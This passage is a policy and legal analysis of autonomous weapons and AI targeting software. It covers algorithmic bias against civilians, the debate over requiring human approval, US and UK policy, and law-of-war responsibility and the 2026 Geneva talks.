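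Hardly anyone objects to a ship's missile defence firing without approval, because it targets missiles rather than people and waiting could get the crew killed. Developers still had to decide what counts as an incoming missile, perhaps from its speed and direction, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 show that such systems can misidentify friendly aircraft. The risk of such a mistake is low far out at sea with no other aircraft nearby, but under a busy flight path the same criteria could cause the system to shoot down an airliner.

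### Whether judgement disappears or only moves

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that these weapons don't remove human judgement, because people exercise it earlier. In a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argues that human judgement over the use of force requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Blanchard and Bruun similarly describe autonomous weapons as carrying out generalised decisions that people made in advance, such as which types of target to attack. Bode describes human agency in targeting as spread across many places and connected systems.

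When no human approves the shot, people have still written the target profile and launched the weapon. Their involvement offers little reassurance about developer bias, because some of the judgement moves to the developers, who are furthest from the target and may have finished their work years earlier.

The usual answer is that judging a type of target in advance is different from judging a particular person at the moment of the shot. A developer might write a profile for men carrying rifles on a closed road after dark, and a commander might reasonably agree that such men are fighters. At two in the morning, the weapon detects a man who has deserted and is walking home with his rifle on his back. Neither the developer nor the commander could have taken his desertion into account, because it happened after the last human decision.

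Taken literally, this answer implies that much ordinary warfare is wrong. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't judge each soldier in it, and in a war between states the law generally lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of their status. A more defensible version would be based on how much could have changed between the last human judgement and the impact. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody chose.

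If a drone loses its radio link just after a person has selected a truck, the human judgement it relies on may be only 40 seconds old. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) discusses such "last mile targeting" separately from decision support. A weapon that searches for a whole day relies on a day-old judgement, made before anyone had seen the people it might strike. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. A landmine can stay active for decades, and Blanchard and Bruun note that people sometimes classify mines as autonomous weapons.

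### Fewer mistakes against human decision

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in doubtful situations where a frightened soldier might shoot. It also wouldn't shoot to avenge a dead friend. Arkin thinks robots could avoid confirmation bias too, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. He doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly, but he thinks they could eventually behave better than soldiers.

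Arkin's argument that machines could avoid the mistakes soldiers make under stress deserves serious consideration, given how badly people performed in Kabul. But an army can get some of that benefit while keeping a human operator, because someone flying a drone from a distant base isn't in danger either. Replacing the operator also wouldn't remove developer bias, which comes from people working calmly in an office. Their software can flag delivery drivers four times as often as everyone else without anger playing any part.

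Armies could measure whether machines make fewer mistakes. The trial described earlier would test the software alone as well as people working with it. If the software alone hit fewer civilians in every group under realistic conditions, Arkin would have a strong argument that requiring human approval leads to more deaths.

The philosopher Peter Asaro would not consider even that result sufficient. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to do it, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process. He draws on legal due process, which lets people appeal to human understanding and question whether a rule should apply to their case.

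The two positions conflict most sharply if the machine really is better. In the invented district, improved software acting alone might hit 100 civilians, compared with the 308 hit under the old software and its approver. Keeping the old arrangement so that a human decides would then lead to 208 more deaths, which would be very hard to justify to the victims' families.

But the army has another choice, which is to give the improved software's list to an approver. If he can only remove names, he can't raise the number of civilians above 100. The army then has to weigh Asaro's principle against the time approval takes and the fighters the approver wrongly spares. Those drawbacks are greatest when a missile is approaching or the enemy is jamming the radio link, and much smaller when the target is a man asleep at a known address.

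The ICRC draws on both kinds of argument. It has warned, as Anews reports, that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to obey the law that protects civilians. In its 2021 position, it also raised ethical concerns about replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. A ban on targeting people would rule out the perfect weapon but allow a suitably restricted ship's defence.

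Scharre is much more worried about weapons that search for targets over a wide area than about the supervised defensive systems that dozens of countries have to protect ships, bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for people to handle. Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but rejects them for close ground combat, where a child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

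Ramos predicts that more data and computing power won't close this gap, because he thinks AI computes but doesn't judge. This prediction is the less certain part of his argument, since software may well get better at interpreting such scenes. His point about the surroundings doesn't depend on any prediction. A missile over an empty ocean can be recognised from physical signs, while classifying the child requires assumptions about what children do there. Ramos would welcome AI that compares sensor feeds and flags contradictions, which he thinks might have changed the outcome in 2009.

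### What American and British policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require anyone to approve each shot. When the directive came out, a Pentagon official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up ambiguities left from the 2012 version.

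The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. For developer bias, these may matter more than the phrase about human judgement, because testing is the last stage at which anyone could catch a weapon's bias against herders before it fires at them. To catch it, testers would have to measure errors for herders separately. The directive does not cover mines, which can leave the longest gap between a human decision and an explosion.

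The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and requires yearly reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major change in policy. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor with a stop button would satisfy that definition without approving any shots. The memorandum also forbids embedding "ideological bias", but that wouldn't cover a mistaken belief about prepaid phones, because the belief isn't ideological.

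American targeting doctrine has moved the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision approved in April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both the reply and the doctrine could be true, since the doctrine is about the future. It would help to know which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

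Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because it considered current AI too unreliable, so better technology could remove that objection. The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. At the end of September, Hegseth ordered officials to plan a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps in December. The command is still a proposal, and Congress would have to be notified.

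In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates, which was already looser than requiring a person to choose every target.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that British officials were considering dropping requirements that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The article also says AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents people from controlling them.

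Jamming is a good reason to want a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link, but a much weaker reason to let it choose a new target. An army could let the drone continue towards a truck that a person selected, and require it to break off if it lost sight of the truck. The army would lose some attacks on real fighters this way. Officials who think it would lose too many should say how many, because the enemy's indifference to human approval doesn't establish the number.

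Britain may also lack the evidence to judge the results. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If this criticism is right, the ministry couldn't tell whether removing human approval had increased or reduced that harm.

### Limits in place of approval

If nobody approves the individual shot, people can still restrict what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Blanchard and Bruun list all three among the controls that designers can build in.

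Limiting the types of target reduces the assumptions developers have to make. Software can recognise a tank or a missile largely by its physical features, but it has to infer membership of an armed group from proxies. Limiting a weapon to objects doesn't always help, though. A house becomes a command post because of what people do inside it, so a weapon that targets command posts would also depend on proxies.

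Limits on place and duration reduce the number of civilians the weapon encounters. For example, a weapon might circle a road that 20 delivery drivers use every hour and wrongly attack 2% of the drivers it detects. In half an hour it would encounter ten drivers and hit 0.2 on average, or about one driver every five missions. Over 24 hours it would hit nine or ten, if it carried enough ammunition. If the army sent it to a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, it would hit no civilians.

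The developers largely determine the 2% in this example, but the commander controls the other numbers, so he can reduce the harm without knowing the software is biased. The bias remains, since a driver on the road still faces a higher risk than someone from group A. Short missions also give the army more chances to update the weapon's assumptions as civilians change their habits.

A cap on the number of attacks would also help. In a 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre drew attention to how much damage a faulty weapon could do before people regained control of it. Someone who approves every shot can stop the attacks after the weapon hits one delivery van by mistake. Without an approver, the weapon could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. A cap of one attack would force it to stop so that a person could check the result.

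Supervision can add another safeguard if the supervisor has a working link and enough time to use it. If the weapon fires two seconds after identifying a target, the supervisor will probably be too late to save the first driver it targets, but may be able to press the stop button before it fires on a second.

These limits also depend on people. A commander who used the old American database to draw the permitted area around the naval compound in Minab would have included the school. Pressure for more targets reportedly led Israeli staff to lower Lavender's threshold, and it could also lead staff to extend a half-hour mission to a day. An army could have the weapon block any change to its limits until a named officer authorised it, and keep a record of the change and his reasons. However, the officer would still be making a judgement about the mission rather than about the man on the road.

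## Legal duties and responsibility for a biased recommendation

An officer who approves a single strike or a day-long mission may be relying on software that someone else biased years earlier. SIPRI notes that no treaty provision or customary rule of the law of war mentions bias. Lawyers therefore have to work out which existing duty a biased recommendation breaches and who owed that duty.

### A driver mistaken for a fighter

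In the invented district, an approver accepts the software's recommendation and a strike kills a civilian delivery driver. The rule of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians, but the army hasn't necessarily broken it, because the approver thought the driver was a fighter.

The duty of precautions is easier to breach. SIPRI argues that a user who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or taking further steps to verify the target breaches this duty rather than the rule of distinction. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough, without proof that the user intended harm.

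The same death can therefore have different legal consequences. An approver who could have phoned the delivery company for its staff list but didn't has probably breached the duty. An approver who asked for the list, learned that it had burned, and had no way to know that the software made more errors about drivers probably has not. If the army had measured the drivers' higher error rate and kept the scoring anyway, the errors were foreseeable and systematic. Armies have some discretion over what marks a person as a target, but on SIPRI's account it doesn't cover unreasonable criteria that produce such errors, so the army may have broken the rule of distinction too.

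Opposing lawyers would probably dispute the meaning of "feasible", which generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The army could argue that it didn't have time to spend half an hour on every candidate. The driver's family could reply that the army caused the shortage by installing software that produced names faster than its staff could check them. SIPRI partly supports the family, saying that the speed and scale of a system's output must not undermine users' ability to cross-check it. It also wants states to clarify whether the law requires several rounds of verification, with deliberate checks for bias.

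Additional Protocol I also requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. An officer who attacked a man knowing only that he was on the district's list would have a one-in-four chance of killing a civilian, which seems to count as doubt under this rule.

### A family missing from the harm estimate

In the other case, the driver of the white pickup truck really is a fighter, but the harm estimate of zero omits the family in the house beside him, who have no phones. The strike kills him and all eight family members.

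Proportionality depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected, not on how many people died. If the driver was about to bomb a crowded market, eight deaths might not have been excessive even if the commander had known about the family. The faulty estimate would make no difference under this rule, though the duty of precautions might still have required him to wait until the truck moved on. If the driver was a minor courier, eight deaths would very probably have been excessive, and the case would depend on whether the commander should have known that a zero estimate from this software was unreliable.

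A spot check could show whether the software's estimates of zero deaths are reliable. If it found people in 5% of the houses that the software called empty, with an average of eight in each occupied house, a strike next door to a house called empty would kill an expected 0.4 people there, assuming that it killed the whole household. A hundred such strikes would kill about 40 people. A commander who had seen this result could not reasonably rely on an estimate of zero. Not having seen it might excuse a commander, but an army that never ran the check would have a weaker excuse.

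Proportionality is poorly suited to catching this kind of bias because it applies to one attack at a time. An expected 0.4 deaths will seldom look excessive beside the value of a military target, even when 40 deaths among families without phones, added up over many attacks, are plainly a pattern. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to military operations as a whole and, according to SIPRI, arguably covers the design of the software. On this view, leaving whole groups of people out of the data is a failure of precaution, as is negligent data selection, such as taking all the training data from Western media outlets.

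One part of an army may not be able to foresee what another part can. The planners of the strike on the school in Minab could say that they never saw the analyst's 2019 note, but it is much harder for the United States to say that nobody in its armed forces knew. It would be strange for the law to treat a government more leniently because its databases weren't connected.

### Whether the ban on discrimination covers targeting

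The closest existing rule is the ban on "adverse distinction", the law of war's term for discrimination by race, religion, sex or similar criteria. It clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, and it can also cover indirect discrimination. SIPRI gives the example of a prison camp that serves everyone the same meals regardless of religious dietary rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on adverse distinction also applies to choosing whom to attack. The customary rule against adverse distinction in applying humanitarian law has no exception for attacks, which supports applying the ban to targeting. But the part of Additional Protocol I on the means and methods of warfare doesn't expressly prohibit adverse distinction. Some states and experts have said that the ban covers targeting, but most states have hardly addressed the question.

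The checks made by the approver with independent evidence may well satisfy the duty of precautions, but they leave the drivers facing four times the risk of everyone else. If the ban applied, the army would have to justify that difference.

SIPRI takes a four-part test from human rights law. A distinction is arbitrary if it treats people worse than others in a similar situation, because of an identifiable characteristic, without an objective and reasonable justification. The drivers would have difficulty showing that their occupation counts as such a characteristic, since it isn't obviously comparable to race or sex. On the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo give an example that would be easier to argue, in which migrant workers often use prepaid phones. The drivers' case would be much stronger if most of them were migrants from one ethnic group. The army would answer that phone records were the best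 evidence it had, but that would be a poor justification if a staff list could have cleared most of the drivers in an afternoon.

Even if the ban doesn't apply, SIPRI thinks states arguably must prevent discriminatory effects under their duty of constant care. Whether the ban applies may therefore matter less for what an army must do before a strike than for whether the drivers can complain about unequal risk as a wrong in itself.

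### Who answers for the driver's death

Several people contributed to the recommendation that killed the driver, and the law treats them very differently.

| Who | What they may have done wrong | What the law can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assumed that changing phone numbers is a sign of a fighter | Very little, unless he knowingly helped someone commit a crime |
| Company | Sold the software without testing it on drivers | The army may have a claim under the contract, but the family will struggle to sue |
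| Procuring state | Wrote poor requirements or skipped the tests | It owes reparation if its forces broke the law |
| Commander | Ordered 20-second reviews | Discipline, or prosecution if he meant to attack civilians or ignored crimes by his staff |
| Approver | Failed to check | Discipline, or prosecution if he meant to attack a civilian |

Criminal law rarely applies to a biased recommendation because it usually requires a guilty mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. An approver who honestly mistook a civilian for a fighter lacked that intention, however careless he was. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also counted recklessness, which might cover someone who knew that a target list was full of civilians and approved it without reading it. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes,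 but only if a subordinate committed one.

Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for everything its armed forces do, so a state can owe compensation for failing to take required precautions even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But finding a court that can hear the claim is difficult.

Companies have more protection, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air flight 655 sued the American government and the companies that built the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, so the companies never had to defend the design of their displays at a trial. Congress had barred lawsuits over combat in wartime, and the court thought that this protected the manufacturers too. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8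 million, without admitting liability.

An investigator trying to trace the driver's death to the company would need the training data, and SIPRI says access to such data could help establish responsibility. But at the treaty talks in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the agreed report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

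### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers could say that they had warned the army of the risk, or that they could not predict what a system that learns would do. The commander could say that he didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the killing in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their officers don't fully control them but aren't mature enough to be blamed.

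One reply is that the commander did choose to launch a weapon he couldn't predict. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt has similarly argued that a human remains responsible even if nobody controls a particular attack. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would give the victims' families a named person to hold responsible. It might also make a scapegoat of someone who could not have foreseen the result, which is close to the unfairness that worried Sparrow.

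In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. This would compensate victims' families without a search for a culprit, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think someone should be punished.

Sparrow's argument works best for a machine whose choices nobody could have traced back to a person, but developer bias is often easier to trace. If the software flagged drivers because a contractor treated changes of phone number as suspicious, the contractor made that assumption and somebody else accepted the tests. The problem is more that each can truthfully say he did only a small part of the work and expected others to check it.

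In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. She compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame even though a control-room light had made it appear that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

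An approver who gets 20 seconds per name and sees no evidence has little chance of catching a biased recommendation. His signature still makes him easier to trace than a labeller who left the contractor years ago. But some approvers deserve the blame. One who had half an hour, a staff list and a warning about drivers, but clicked "accept" without opening the file, can't reasonably blame the interface. Armies also don't always blame the person nearest to the strike. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for the Kabul drone strike.

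When an autonomous weapon kills a driver, there is no approver to question. The last relevant decision is the launch, so the commander has to take precautions before then. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks 2% of the drivers it detects. If the contractor told the commander about this error rate before he sent the weapon over a busy road for a day, he could have foreseen the deaths and should answer for them. If the contractor reported only an excellent overall accuracy, the commander had much less reason to expect deaths, and the people to question are whoever wrote the tests and whoever in the ministry accepted them.

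### Legal reviews before anyone uses the system

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to determine, while they are still studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI suggests that, besides measuring errors for each group, reviewers could check whether the training data match the place where the army plans to use the system.

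Whether a review must cover decision-support software is less clear. A missile is a weapon, but Lavender is a program that produces names. In the 2020 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska argued for reviewing such systems. The words "means or method of warfare" are broader than "weapon", and software that determines whose name reaches an approver has more influence on who dies than many weapons do. A government could object that this reasoning would require it to review every map and spreadsheet on a headquarters computer. It might be sensible to limit reviews to software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm, although the treaty article's wording does not set that limit.

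A review might also clear the district's software. The legal test is whether the law would prohibit its use, and a careful approver with time and independent evidence could use it lawfully. To be useful, the review would have to consider the software as the army intends to use it, including the 20 seconds.

Updates also weaken these reviews, because a contractor can change the scoring every week, and a review of last year's version is little evidence of how this week's behaves. At the September talks, the United States and France both said that the review of modified systems was unresolved. The review duty in Additional Protocol I doesn't bind the United States, Israel or Türkiye, which are not parties to it. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, and Türkiye said that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

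### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its members work by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

The March 2024 working paper on bias came from Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. SIPRI quotes the nine states' warning that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". It also cites their paper on using weapons reviews to catch bias, giving users access to information about the data, and training military staff. Ireland went further at the same session, saying that a future framework should include positive obligations on bias.

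The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), included clauses on bias, automation bias, human judgement and accountability. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair's team changed the wording on bias in January 2026. The clauses belonged to a list of measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". That phrase treats work against bias as an extra, whereas Bruun and Bo argue that existing law may already require it. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants the text to become binding, so its statement *Box IV* (2026) asked for the phrase to be removed.

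In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. During that week's debate on testing, one delegation said that algorithmic bias was a reason to require realistic simulations, according to the United Nations transcript. A revised draft followed on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it.

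The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript titled the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law, and they explain how people exercise both. Italy noted that people may do so directly or indirectly. Türkiye said it understood the wording to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control. A commander who set the limits of a day-long mission could therefore claim to have exercised judgement over every attack in it.

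The chair also listed measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that people be able to understand its use and likely effects. He didn't mention bias or automation bias. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted and other fundamental changes made at the last minute, so the earlier drafts do not reliably show what the final report requires on bias or automation bias. France said the technical details of testing were still missing, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement. Without details about testing, a state could follow the text and still never measure errors for drivers separately.

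### Who wants a treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also said that these weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm.

The United States praised the new text and asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies. It also asked for smaller groups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It neither endorsed nor ruled out a binding treaty in that statement.

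Supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiating at once. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and Switzerland and South Africa made similar points. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

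The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its August 2026 working paper also recommends limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. This would rule out using them to attack a house that serves as a command post. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured the same limit because of concerns about bias.

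The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, A News reported. The result, due by late 2028, could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, although 163 of them had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before.

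### Whether the talks cover decision-support software

The group's working description covers weapons combined with other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This mostly excludes programs that recommend targets for a human to approve, because they don't engage the targets themselves. Lavender and Maven, as journalists have described them, would therefore fall outside an instrument based on this description, even though the evidence of bias and overreliance in recent wars comes from systems of this kind. States discuss military AI more broadly elsewhere, including at the UN General Assembly.

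Some borderline systems may still fall within the description. In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On that reading, an air-defence system that can fire automatically would count even if its crew usually approves each shot. Targeting software might also count, as a component, if it were connected directly to a weapon.

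The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular enemy formation, but not if they pick only a category and leave the system to decide who or what belongs to it. He did not discuss a commander who accepts all 2,410 names on the district's list with one click and sends armed drones to find them. That commander could claim the exception because he approved a definite list of people, but the software determined who was on it, including the 160 delivery drivers.
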